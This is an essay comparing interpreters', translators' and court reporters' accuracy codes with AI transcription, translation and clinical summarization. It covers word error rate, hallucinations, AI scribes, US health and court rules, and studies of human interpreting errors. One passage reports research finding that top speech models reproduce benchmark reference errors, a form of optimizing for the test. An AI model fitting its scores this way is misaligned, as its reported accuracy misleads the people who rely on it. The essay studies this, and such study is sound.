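# Interpreters' and court reporters' standards of accuracy, applied to AI transcription and summarization

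## How speech becomes a transcript, an interpretation or a summary, and how errors are counted

Interpreters, translators and court reporters pass on other people's words for a living. An interpreter puts speech or signing into another language, a translator does the same for writing, and a court reporter produces the written record of a hearing. Their professional codes forbid them to leave out, add to or change what a speaker said, and require them to be impartial. Software now does similar work. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, condense that text into medical notes, reports and minutes. Health services, probation offices and police forces already use such systems. What standards do we set for people who do this work, and does software meet them?

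### What each kind of output may change

A transcript puts speech into writing in the same language and ideally changes nothing else. How closely it follows the speech depends on its purpose. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", false start and slip of grammar, while a transcript for easy reading may drop them. The linguists Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) point out in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that a missing "um" can be an error in a verbatim transcript but harmless in a readable one.

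Interpretation replaces every word but has to preserve the message. The Alaska Court System's *Definitions and Terminology* describes it as "unrehearsed" and reserves the word "translation" for written text. Sight translation combines the two: an interpreter reads a document aloud in another language. The message includes the speaker's doubts. Delaware Courts give the example of a witness who says "I don't know" and "I suppose" before reaching "yes, I think I saw him there". An English version with only the last few words would be unfaithful, because the uncertainty is part of the answer. San Mateo County Superior Court in California warns its interpreters not to cover for a speaker's flaws in court, although this is customary at international conferences.

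The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters & Translators (NAJIT), a US professional body, rejects summary interpreting in almost all legal settings because a summary has to leave things out. According to NAJIT's *Summary Interpreting in Legal Settings* (2005), an interpreter who condenses testimony must decide which parts are relevant, and interpreters are not qualified to decide that. NAJIT distinguishes summarizing from "economizing", which loses no meaning. For example, English legal phrases often pair two words with the same meaning, such as "goods and chattels", and an interpreter can render the pair with one word.

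A summary may omit and reword, but it may not add or change a fact. The clinical note that an AI scribe drafts from a consultation is a summary in this sense, though it also sorts the conversation under headings and often replaces the patient's words with clinical terms.

### From sound to words

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the common design of a speech recognizer, which OpenAI's Whisper shares. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures how the energy in each slice is spread across low and high frequencies. A word in ordinary conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 slices. A neural network called the encoder turns these measurements into numbers that represent the sounds in their context. A second network, the decoder, then produces the text one letter,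 word or part of a word at a time.

For every position the decoder computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the encoded audio and the text so far. For audio X and a text of n pieces, the probability of the whole text is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

The simplest version of the software picks the most probable piece of text at each step. Other versions keep several candidate sentences and choose the best one at the end.

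The output therefore rests on two kinds of evidence, the sound and the preceding words. When the sound is clear, they mostly agree. When a speaker mumbles a word or a door slams, the preceding words influence the output more, and the transcript shows a likely continuation that looks the same as the rest of the text. Some recognizers instead label each slice of audio independently of the others. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers need to attach a separate language model to these recognizers because they don't learn what word order to expect.

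All three kinds of unfaithfulness can start during speech recognition. An omission occurs when the software outputs nothing for audible speech, usually without marking a gap. An alteration occurs when the software assigns a higher probability to a similar-sounding word than to the one spoken. Additions are often small, such as an "a" that the speaker skipped but grammar requires. Occasionally they are whole invented sentences, or hallucinations, which *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the audio no longer adequately constraining the output. Unclear speech is a particular hazard. In the British recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied, the software supplied words for 57 of the 69 stretches that the researchers could not make out.

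### From transcript to note

Many systems label the speakers before summarizing. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, describes how software groups the stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice, then assigns each voice a role, such as doctor or patient. A wrong label can make the record false even when every word is correct, because it turns a clinician's question into a patient's statement. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* includes clinicians' accounts of such cases, including a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient.

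A language model then receives the transcript with instructions and usually a template. It generates the note piece by piece, much as the decoder does, but from text instead of sound. In this two-stage design, it cannot check the recording for words that the recognizer lost. It can also make its own errors. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, lists notes that record examinations that never took place (addition), leave out symptoms (omission) or misinterpret remarks about treatment (alteration).

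In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much small transcription errors affect the notes written from a transcript. They transcribed recordings of 272 simulated consultations with Whisper large-v3 and had the language model Qwen3-235B turn each transcript into a structured note. Then they mixed background noise into the same recordings and kept everything else fixed. Steady noise of the kind found in an office, a cafeteria or traffic raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In the notes, intense pain "for the last two hours" became pain for two days, and a patient's ability to climb three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps. One reservation is that another language model, GPT-5.2, graded the notes, though against a list of facts that physicians had checked.

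### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It needs a reference transcript, which is a careful human transcript of the same recording. A program lines up the two texts so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other. It counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

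WER = (S + D + I) / N

Harrington and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this measure with a speaker who says "I was at home", so that N is 4.

| ASR output | Error | WER | Effect on the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was at home | 1 substitution | 1/4 = 25% | It now concerns someone else |
| I was home | 1 deletion | 1/4 = 25% | Same meaning, though no longer verbatim |
| I was not at home | 1 insertion | 1/4 = 25% | It now means the opposite |

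In a police interview, the first error attributes the speaker's alibi to another man, and the third negates it. The second would matter only to someone who needs the exact words. The example also shows that the three counts do not match the three ways of being unfaithful. The scoring program counts the extra "not" as an insertion, but the word changes the meaning of the whole statement, as deleting a "not" would.

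WER can also exceed 100 percent, because a system can insert any number of extra words. One misheard word can count as several errors. Harrington and colleagues' software transcribed "summer's" as "some of us", which standard scoring counts as three errors. Plain WER also doesn't account for who was speaking, so Nolan and Burke (2026) count wrong-speaker errors separately in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*.

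Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether word error rate (WER) tracks harm. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with transcripts by Google's Chirp or Deepgram's Nova-3, and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER separated harmless errors from serious ones poorly. Scores that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The researchers had left out perfect transcripts and added some very poor ones, so the result applies to flawed transcripts, not typical ones.

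### Current error rates

The best-known public comparison is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face hosts. The paper *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with results up to March 27, 2026. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average WER on English clips of up to 30 seconds, at 5.42 percent. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had the lowest on longer recordings, at 7.32 percent. Whisper large-v3, the model in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, had a WER of 7.44 percent on the short clips and 11.2 percent on the longer recordings.

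The figures have improved since. On November 25, 2026, Harrington and colleagues found that the top systems on the live leaderboard had error rates of around 4.4 percent. The best system made about 2 errors per 100 words on read speech, such as audiobooks, and 5 to 12 on spontaneous speech, such as meetings. The higher range is the relevant one for interviews, consultations and testimony, which are mostly spontaneous speech.

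Even that range may make the systems look more accurate than they are. Sayed and colleagues tested two older NVIDIA recognizers and got error rates of 7 to 8 percent on clean recordings and 14 to 16 percent when the microphone was far from the speaker. The leaderboard also removes punctuation, capitals and filler words from both texts before comparing them, so a system that drops every "um" isn't penalized. A low error rate there is therefore no evidence that a system can produce a verbatim transcript for a legal record.

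A test can also score an unfaithful transcript above a faithful one if its reference transcripts contain errors. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches that the leaderboard includes. The reference transcripts have errors in about 3 percent of their words. Some omit courtesies, for example, and have "Mr. President" where the speaker said "Thank you, Mr. President". The highest-scoring models tended to reproduce these errors even though the audio contradicted them, and in some cases they output the correct number after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. The researchers work for Hume AI, which has its own speech products, but they have published their method for others to repeat.

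### Scoring a summary

WER does not work for summaries. If a 150-word note is scored against a 1,500-word consultation, at least 1,350 words count as deletions, so the WER cannot fall below 90 percent, however good the note is. Scoring the note against a reference summary does not solve the problem. If the reference reads "No fever", then "Denies fever" (one substitution in two words) and "Fever" (one deletion in two words) both score 50 percent, although the first means nearly the same as the reference and the second means the opposite.

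Some programs convert both texts into numerical representations and measure how similar these are. They can recognize a paraphrase, but they are weak at detecting small errors that matter in a record. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a paper on scoring text recognition, cites evidence that BERTScore, a popular measure of this type, responds only weakly to errors such as a changed figure.

Researchers often measure accuracy by counting mistakes. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, 46 of 2,160 data points were wrong, or about 2 percent. Of these, 36 were incorrect entries and 10 were omissions. A count like this is easy to understand, but it gives every mistake the same weight. One of the 36 incorrect entries recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy, and it counts the same as a drug strength of 160 mg recorded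 in place of 145 mg. The choice of unit also affects how serious the errors seem. If a note has 50 data points, an error rate of 2 percent per point is the same as an average of one error per note, which sounds far worse. Definitions vary as well. *Beyond human ears* mentions hallucination rates of around 1 to 3 percent, but notes that some studies count only false statements as hallucinations, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

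Grading each error by its severity addresses the problem illustrated by the prawn allergy. Evaluators of live subtitles and translations have such schemes, and Jiang and colleagues scored whole notes from 1 (critical failure) to 5 (clinically equivalent), counting 1 and 2 as unsafe. But experts disagree about what is severe. In Ellis and colleagues' study, two clinicians gave the same grade in 79 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. Severity also depends on how someone later uses the record. In Harrington and colleagues' study, software changed "I didn't know that" to "I don't know that", an error that is trivial in most conversations but could be decisive in a fraud trial.

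The most thorough way to check a summary is to break it into single claims and look for each one in the source. This finds additions and alterations but not omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. Jiang and colleagues therefore also made a list of facts for each consultation, and counted any fact that appeared in only the list or only the note. But someone has to decide which facts to list, which is the same judgment of relevance that NAJIT would not let interpreters make.

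The result of an accuracy check also depends on which source is used. Jiang and colleagues tried a safeguard that required the language model to support its safety-related entries with exact quotations from the transcript, and deleted entries without one. This reduced unsafe notes in heavy noise but made the notes somewhat less complete. However, the quotations came from the machine's transcript, so if the recognizer had already turned two hours into two days, "two days" would pass the check. Only the recording or a careful human transcript could expose the error. A list of facts also doesn't easily capture hesitation. The Delaware witness's answer would probably be listed as a single claim, that the witness saw the man there, and a summary that left out the hesitation would still get a perfect score.

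## What interpreters' and translators' codes require

A court interpreter who dropped the hesitation from the Delaware witness's answer would break a written rule. In the US federal courts, that rule is in U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters*, whose nine clauses apply to every interpreter hired by contract. Interpreters who take the oath become officers of the court for the length of the assignment. State courts can draw on a similar text, Hewitt's *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*. It comes from a guide by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises state courts, and includes commentary on most of its rules. The codes of Florida, Iowa and Nevada share much of its wording.

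Apart from confidentiality and courtroom manners, these codes mostly impose seven duties: to leave nothing out, add nothing, change nothing, stay impartial, mark what is unclear, correct errors, and take responsibility for the result.

### Complete and accurate

The first federal clause and the model code both require a "complete and accurate" interpretation. Interpreters may not change "what is stated or written", leave out any of it, add to it or explain it. The federal clause also requires interpreters to preserve "the level of language used".

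Interpreters must preserve a speaker's level of language, or register, whether it is informal or formal. If a witness says that the cops nabbed his cousin, the interpreter may not change this to "the police arrested my cousin". If a judge asks a defendant whether he waives his right to a preliminary hearing, the interpreter keeps the legal terms rather than simplifying them. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) tells interpreters to keep the register even if the listener doesn't fully understand it.

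The codes are strict because they aim to put someone who speaks no English in the same position as an English speaker, not a better one. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* says the person should understand as much as an English speaker with the same education and intelligence would. An English-speaking defendant who doesn't know what "waive" means has to ask a lawyer or the judge, and so does a defendant with an interpreter. For the same reason, an interpreter may translate the words on a court form but may not explain what the form is for.

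According to the commentary in Hewitt, interpreters should render every statement, even one that is "non-responsive, obscene, rambling, or incoherent", and should keep apparent misstatements. If a lawyer asks a witness what time he got home and he replies that his brother still had a car in those days, the English version has to be equally unresponsive. A tidier answer would hide whether the witness is evasive, confused or didn't follow the question, which the jury is entitled to weigh. If he says Tuesday when he plainly means Thursday, the interpreter says Tuesday. The Florida and Iowa commentaries also require interpreters to keep ambiguities. None of these passages mentions hesitation, but the model code's duty to conserve "every element of information" and the speaker's style seems to cover it.

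Nevada's commentary discusses two harder cases. In one, a defendant starts shouting obscenities at a witness during testimony. The interpreter has to put all of it into English, even though it hurts the defense and the interpreter is working with the defense team. In the other, a witness weeps. A sad tone of voice is enough, and the interpreter should not weep too, because imitation might look like mockery and the judge and jury can see the tears for themselves. Sign language interpreters are an exception because facial expressions and body movements are part of the language.

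The accuracy clause also requires interpreters to correct their own errors. The US wording covers errors that the interpreter discovers "during the proceeding". In Iowa, when two interpreters work as a team, the resting interpreter must keep listening, and asks the judge's permission to raise any rendering that seems wrong.

The *Florida Rules for Certification and Regulation of Spoken Language Court Interpreters* add "summarizing" to a list of forbidden acts that also includes "omitting". An interpreter therefore can't defend a shortened version by saying that it included everything important. Anyone defending an AI summary of testimony would have to make the same argument. Florida's committee notes add that if a court officer or a party asks an interpreter to omit or amend something said on the record, the interpreter must refuse and explain that it would violate the code. Only the court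 can direct otherwise, and it must do so on the record.

### When words and meaning conflict

None of these codes equates accuracy with literal translation. Under the model code, word-for-word renderings are inappropriate when they distort the meaning. An interpreter can usually stay close to both the words and the meaning, but must choose between them when interpreting an idiom.

Suppose a witness in a fraud trial says of the defendant, "Me tomó el pelo." This literally means "He took my hair," but Spanish speakers use it to say that someone fooled them, whether in harmless teasing or to deceive them.

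| English version | Effect |
|---|---|
| He took my hair | Keeps the words, but describes an assault that never happened |
| He was pulling my leg | Natural English, but suggests a joke |
| He swindled me | Natural English, but accuses the defendant of the crime |
| He made a fool of me | Leaves both readings open, but loses the image |

The last version is probably the best, and the clearest support for it is in Iowa's rule. That rule requires the "closest natural equivalent" of the message and forbids changes to "the meaning of what is stated or written", while the federal clause forbids changes to what is stated. Under the federal wording, a pedantic lawyer could object that the witness said nothing about fools. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because Iowa's comments also tell interpreters to avoid "adding or omitting words or phrases", which favors a more literal version,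 and all the state commentaries reject literal versions that mislead.

Evasive answers carry the opposite risk, that a natural rendering will be clearer than the original. A lawyer asks, "Did you sign this contract?" and the witness replies, "Pues, esa es mi firma" ("Well, that's my signature"). "Yes" would be shorter and is very likely what he means. But he has only conceded that the signature is his, not that he signed this document, and he may be about to claim that somebody copied the signature. An interpreter who says "yes" removes an ambiguity that the witness left, perhaps on purpose.

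When no English phrase keeps both readings, the interpreter asks the judge's permission to explain the problem, and in Iowa then offers the most accurate version possible. Under Florida's rules, the interpreter speaks in the third person ("The interpreter requests that...") so that nobody mistakes the remark for testimony. In the fraud trial, the interpreter could tell the court that the expression can mean either teasing or swindling, and the lawyer could then ask the witness which one he meant. A translation program typically outputs one version, and a reader who knows only English has no way to tell that the original could be read differently.

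### Impartiality, impediments and qualifications

Interpreters must be impartial and avoid the appearance of bias. During a case they may not chat with parties, witnesses, jurors or lawyers, and federal court interpreters may take payment only from the court, with a narrow exception when no other interpreter is available. Under the model code, an interpreter should not serve in circumstances such as friendship with a party, a financial interest in the outcome, or earlier work for the police on the same case. In Iowa and Nevada, the interpreter must instead disclose such ties, and the judge decides whether the interpreter may serve. In Nevada, one person also shouldn't interpret for both the defendant and the prosecution's witnesses.

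Some impartiality rules, such as those about family ties to a defendant, have no equivalent for software. But impartiality also applies to wording. The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, AUSIT (2012), states that practitioners "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed". Software can do any of these without having an interest in the outcome.

The rule on impediments perhaps demands the most of interpreters compared with what machines do. Interpreters have to assess "at all times" whether they can do the job, and tell the judge immediately if they have doubts. The model code gives the examples of a room that is too noisy, two people talking at once, and a witness who speaks too fast. Interpreters should ask for breaks before they tire, and for a short recess if an expert witness suddenly uses unfamiliar terms. The software that Harrington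 and colleagues tested, by contrast, usually supplied words for unclear speech.

Florida applies the same caution to recordings, the source of most machine transcripts. Its notes discourage courts from having interpreters translate audio on the spot because it is so difficult. If a judge orders it anyway, the interpreter should comply but state on the record that they cannot certify the translation's accuracy.

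Interpreters must give a complete and truthful account of their certifications, training and experience. Courts rely on this account because a judge who speaks no Vietnamese cannot tell a good Vietnamese interpreter from a poor one. For the same reason, AUSIT treats accepting an assignment as an implicit declaration of competence, and members who discover that an assignment is beyond their competence must tell the client at once. In practice, however, according to the original printing of the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, research showed that courts must often rely on bilingual people with no training as interpreters.

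### Hospitals, Australia and written translation

Health care interpreters in the United States work under similar rules with a different aim. The *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), forbids "adding, omitting, or substituting". The interpreter repeats everything, even remarks that seem "redundant, irrelevant, or rude". But NCIHC's *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004) also allows an interpreter to act as an advocate when a patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk and milder steps have failed. A court interpreter may never do that. The difference makes sense, because a trial has opposing sides and a consultation normally doesn't.

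The council is now revising both documents, and the draft goes further. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes the code as "outcome-based" rather than a list of rigid rules, with interpreters considering which action will best serve the people in the room. Accuracy and completeness remain among the principles, but NCIHC's *Core Values* lists fidelity to the meaning of the message alongside three values from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The draft doesn't set one ranking of these values for all cases. An interpreter who notices that a patient has misunderstood a dose would have firmer grounds to speak up than under a strict reading of the accuracy rule, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether an interpreter had broken the code.

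AUSIT's code covers courts, hospitals and written translation. It defines accuracy as "optimal and complete" transfer of the "content and intent" of the message. "Optimal" implies that a perfect version may not exist, and "intent" puts AUSIT closer to Iowa than to the federal clause. It is otherwise strict. Members must promptly correct their mistakes, and this duty isn't limited to mistakes they find during the assignment. They may not offer advocacy, guidance or advice while interpreting, and if an employer gives them such tasks, they must insist on a clear separation between those tasks and interpreting. A working group has been revising this code too since August 2025, according to NAATI's *AUSIT Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct Review*.

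Translators of written texts have more freedom than interpreters. They also have less excuse for errors, because they have time to look up terms, ask the client and correct a draft before anyone sees it. The American Translators Association (ATA) asks its members to convey meaning faithfully, accurately and impartially, but its code does not forbid every change, as the courts do. The international standard for translation services, ISO 17100, deals mainly with the process. Its 2015 edition requires translators to work in line with the purpose of the project, so an advertising translator may rewrite a slogan that would not work abroad. A contract translator does not have this freedom, because the purpose is to produce an exact equivalent.

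ISO 17100 requires the translator to check the draft and a second qualified person to then compare the whole translation with the source text. Translators need a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of experience. The standard excludes raw machine output that a person then edits, which ISO 18587 covers.

### Is the interpreter a neutral conduit?

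In *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), Cecilia Wadensjö analyzed recorded conversations between Swedish officials or health workers and Russian speakers. The interpreters passed on messages and also managed the conversation by deciding when to cut in, asking for clarification and signaling whose turn it was to speak. Wadensjö argued that this coordination is part of the job rather than a lapse, although people often picture interpreters as only passing on messages unchanged.

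For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson observed Spanish interpreters in US courts and found that they routinely changed the style of testimony, for example by making it more formal. She then had mock jurors listen to different versions of the same testimony. They found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept the witness's polite "sir" than when the interpreter dropped it. In *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), Sandra Hale reported that interpreters in Australian courts tended to leave out small words such as "well" and "now" from lawyers' questions. Lawyers use these words to challenge a witness or keep control of an answer, so without them a hostile question could sound neutral to the witness.

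The objection to the codes is that they demand something impossible. Every rendering involves choices that affect how listeners judge the speaker, and a code that denies this encourages interpreters to hide those choices. Maurizio Viezzi, a scholar of interpreting at the University of Trieste, makes a milder criticism in *Rules of Professional Conduct*. He considers most of the rules plain common sense, but calls those on accuracy "inherently fuzzy" and those on impartiality "potentially controversial". AUSIT's own members also debated the practitioner's role and autonomy at length when it rewrote its code, according to *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics*.

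Defenders can fairly reply that these codes treat interpreters as more than conduits. The codes ask for skill and judgment, reject literal renderings that mislead, and let interpreters interrupt for clarification as long as everyone knows the interpreter is the one speaking. The experiments can also count against giving interpreters more license. If a missing "sir" changes what jurors think of a witness, interpreters should take more care over style. Hale draws this conclusion and defends accurate interpreting against the view that interpreters should mediate. An interpreter who mediates decides what the two sides need to hear, taking that decision away from them.

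The critics accurately describe what interpreters do, but the defenders are mostly right about what interpreters should aim for. If no translation is neutral, translation software makes the same kind of choices, and it can't tell the court about them as an interpreter can.

### How often human interpreters err

Interpreters often fall short of the accuracy their codes aim for. Glenn Flores, a pediatrician, led the two best-known counts of interpreting errors. For *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), Flores, Laws and colleagues recorded and transcribed 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a hospital's pediatric clinic. Hospital interpreters worked in six. In the others, a nurse, a social worker or, in one case, the patient's 11-year-old sibling interpreted.

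The researchers counted 396 errors, an average of 31 per visit. Of these, 52 percent were omissions, 16 percent were wrong or nonexistent words, 13 percent were substitutions, 10 percent were the interpreter's own opinions and 8 percent were additions. The researchers judged that 63 percent of the errors could have affected the child's care. One interpreter left out a question about drug allergies. Another told a mother to put an oral antibiotic into her child's ears. Even among the hospital interpreters' errors, 53 percent could have affected care, compared with 77 percent of the untrained helpers' errors.

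Flores, Abreu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012). They recorded 57 visits at the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts and found 1,884 errors, or about 33 per visit.

| Who interpreted | Visits | Share of errors with potential clinical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
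| Untrained helper | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

By this measure, an untrained helper was therefore no safer than having no interpreter. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less training. Only 2 percent of the better-trained group's errors were potentially harmful, compared with 12 percent for the other group. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially harmful error in every four visits for the better-trained group and four in every visit for the other. Years of experience made no significant difference.

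Both studies are small and cover only Spanish, in children's medicine, in one country. Their overall shares of risky errors, 63 and 18 percent, are so far apart that the settings or the way errors were judged almost certainly differed. The counts are per visit, not per word, so they can't be compared with a word error rate. Still, the studies provide a realistic human baseline for an AI interpreter in a hospital, which is a professional who makes a dozen or more mistakes per visit, or quite often a relative who makes worse ones, rather than the flawless interpreter the codes describe.

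### How the rules apply to machine translation

US health regulations make the codes' central requirement law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination, including against people with limited English, in health programs that receive federal money. The regulations under it require hospitals and other covered organizations to offer a qualified interpreter and use a qualified translator. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the US health department's (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, quotes the definitions of these two terms. Both interpreters and translators must work "without changes, omissions, or additions" while preserving tone, sentiment and emotional level, and must follow generally accepted ethics principles.

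The regulation allows machine translation on a condition. Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* reproduces, a qualified human translator must review the output in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

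A consent form or a set of discharge instructions would meet all three. The law firm Sheppard Mullin concludes in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) that many health care documents will meet at least one. Under the HHS letter, a paramedic, for example, may use a translation program right away in an emergency if no other language help is available, but a qualified translator has to check the translation as soon as practicable. For texts that don't need review, the letter says patients should get a warning about possible errors.

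The rule does not say how the reviewer should check a translation, whereas ISO 17100 requires a comparison with the source. The HHS letter also defines machine translation as text-based, which leaves the status of live AI interpretation of speech unclear. Organizations must still offer a qualified interpreter, who has to adhere to professional ethics, and it is hard to see how a program could do that. But Sheppard Mullin finds that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI. A California bill, AB 1242, would have excluded AI without human review from that state's definition of a qualified interpreter, but a committee held it back on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025). Because the federal rule concerns people with limited English, it does not require anyone to review the AI-drafted note of a consultation between two English speakers.

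The review requirement was still in the federal code as of July 20, 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only insofar as they covered gender identity, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. Enforcement is less certain. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that, under a new rule for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against national-origin discrimination, HHS will no longer use disparate impact (unequal effects without proof of intent) to establish discrimination. It is unclear how much this will affect language services, where the harm is seldom intentional.

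The most detailed guidance for courts comes from the NCSC. Spulak (2025), in *Machine Translation*, advises courts never to use machine translation for courtroom interactions or to convey legal information. Staff may use it to direct a visitor to the bathroom, make a referral or get a first idea of what someone needs. They may also use it to produce drafts of forms, instructions and transcripts, which a professional legal translator must then review. Under the guidance, courts should tell people when they are reading machine output, get their consent before using it in person, and give them a way to complain. The disclaimer partly replaces an interpreter's personal duty to report impediments, and the complaints procedure partly replaces the duty to correct errors. Both are weaker than those duties because they rely on the person with limited English to notice that something is wrong.

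Spulak also cites older Justice Department guidance that strongly discourages unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer. That guidance may no longer reflect federal policy, because the department has since issued new guidance, which the National Immigration Law Center criticizes in *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025).

Some of the evidence for keeping machines out of the courtroom is dated. Spulak relies partly on a 2021 study of Google Translate, which rendered emergency department instructions accurately 94 percent of the time in Spanish but only 55 percent in Armenian. Translation systems have changed a great deal since then. More recently, the Superior Court in Orange County, California, built its own translation tool on Microsoft Azure and trained it on court vocabulary. Certified translators scored its output.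 *AI in court translation* (Runyon, 2025) reports that 80 percent of the Spanish translations were usable as they stood, 17 percent needed minor corrections and 3 percent had major errors. For Vietnamese, the figures were 57, 39 and 4 percent. These are respectable results for drafts, but the first phase covered mainly educational materials and video scripts, Runyon gives no sample size, and nobody scored human translators' first drafts for comparison.

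The kinds of errors that translation software makes are a better reason for caution. Spanish speakers often leave out the pronoun, and Turkish and Hungarian have a single pronoun for "he" and "she". Translation software has tended to use "he" in these cases, or to guess from stereotypes that a doctor is a man and a nurse is a woman. In a witness statement, that adds a detail the witness never gave. A human interpreter can also guess wrongly, but has a duty to ask. NCSC staff also watched a court try out a translation tool that kept translating "court" as a place to play sports. Visitors were confused, and employees couldn't work out why because they didn't speak the target language.

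## What court reporters' codes require

When a witness testifies through an interpreter, the court reporter takes down the interpreter's English, not the witness's own words. Under the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, readers of a federal transcript assume the witness answered in another language unless the reporter adds "(in English)". An interpreter's mistake therefore enters the record as testimony, and the reporter can introduce others.

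The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) is the main US professional body for stenographers, who write machine shorthand. The American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers (AAERT) represents digital reporters, who record the audio and log who is speaking so that someone can type the transcript later.

### From shorthand to certificate

A stenographer's machine has only 22 main keys, and the stenographer presses several at once, like a pianist playing a chord. The left hand writes the consonants that begin a syllable, the thumbs write the vowels, and the right hand writes the consonants that end it. Some letters need a combination of keys. At the start of a syllable, for example, T, P and H together stand for N, and H and R stand for L. One stroke can record a whole syllable or, with abbreviations, a common phrase.

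Software converts each stroke into English using a dictionary the reporter has built over the years, and leaves the raw shorthand where it finds no match. The reporter then corrects the draft against the notes and often against a backup recording. Some reporters also pay a proofreader and a scopist, who specializes in editing these drafts. Lawyers can sometimes read the unedited text on a screen during the hearing, but the reporter signs only the finished transcript. U.S. Courts' *Transcript Format* requires the label "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only" on every page of the unedited text and forbids certifying it.

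Before software converted shorthand into text, reporters often dictated their notes to a typist. This caused an error in the transcript of a narcotics trial, described in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carter* (1965). In the transcript, a detective testified that he took a taxi to a street corner, "where Bob, Lee and I entered my automobile". A narcotics agent had not mentioned any Bob, and the defense told the jury that the two officers contradicted each other. The judge checked his own notes and sent the reporter back to the shorthand, which showed that the detective had said "whereupon", not "where Bob". The judge told the jury about the error and gave the defense more time to sum up.

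### The legal weight of a certified transcript

The defense appealed, arguing that the judge had no power to change a certified transcript. The statute at issue, 28 U.S.C. § 753, requires federal district courts to record their sessions "verbatim by shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method". The method is subject to the judge's approval and to regulations of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Courts must record everything in open court in criminal cases, and in other cases unless the parties and the judge agree otherwise.

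A certified transcript "shall be deemed prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony, so courts accept it as correct until somebody shows that it isn't. The appeal judges in *Carter* held that the words "prima facie" imply a court can correct the transcript. They added that if the defense had insisted on "Bob", it might have had the right to cross-examine the reporter and call expert witnesses.

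The statute leaves the method open but requires "the reporter or other individual designated to produce the record" to certify the result. In the standard federal wording, that person certifies "a correct transcript from the record of proceedings". This means only that the transcript matches the notes or the recording, which may themselves be wrong. Someone who types up another reporter's notes certifies the transcript "to the best of my ability" and also declares that they have no financial interest in the case and do not work for and are not related to any of the parties.

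A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial, usually without a judge in the room. According to the New Mexico Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings' *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001), the reporter certifies that they swore in the witness, that they took the testimony themselves, and that the transcript is true and accurate.

### Competence, impartiality and preserved notes

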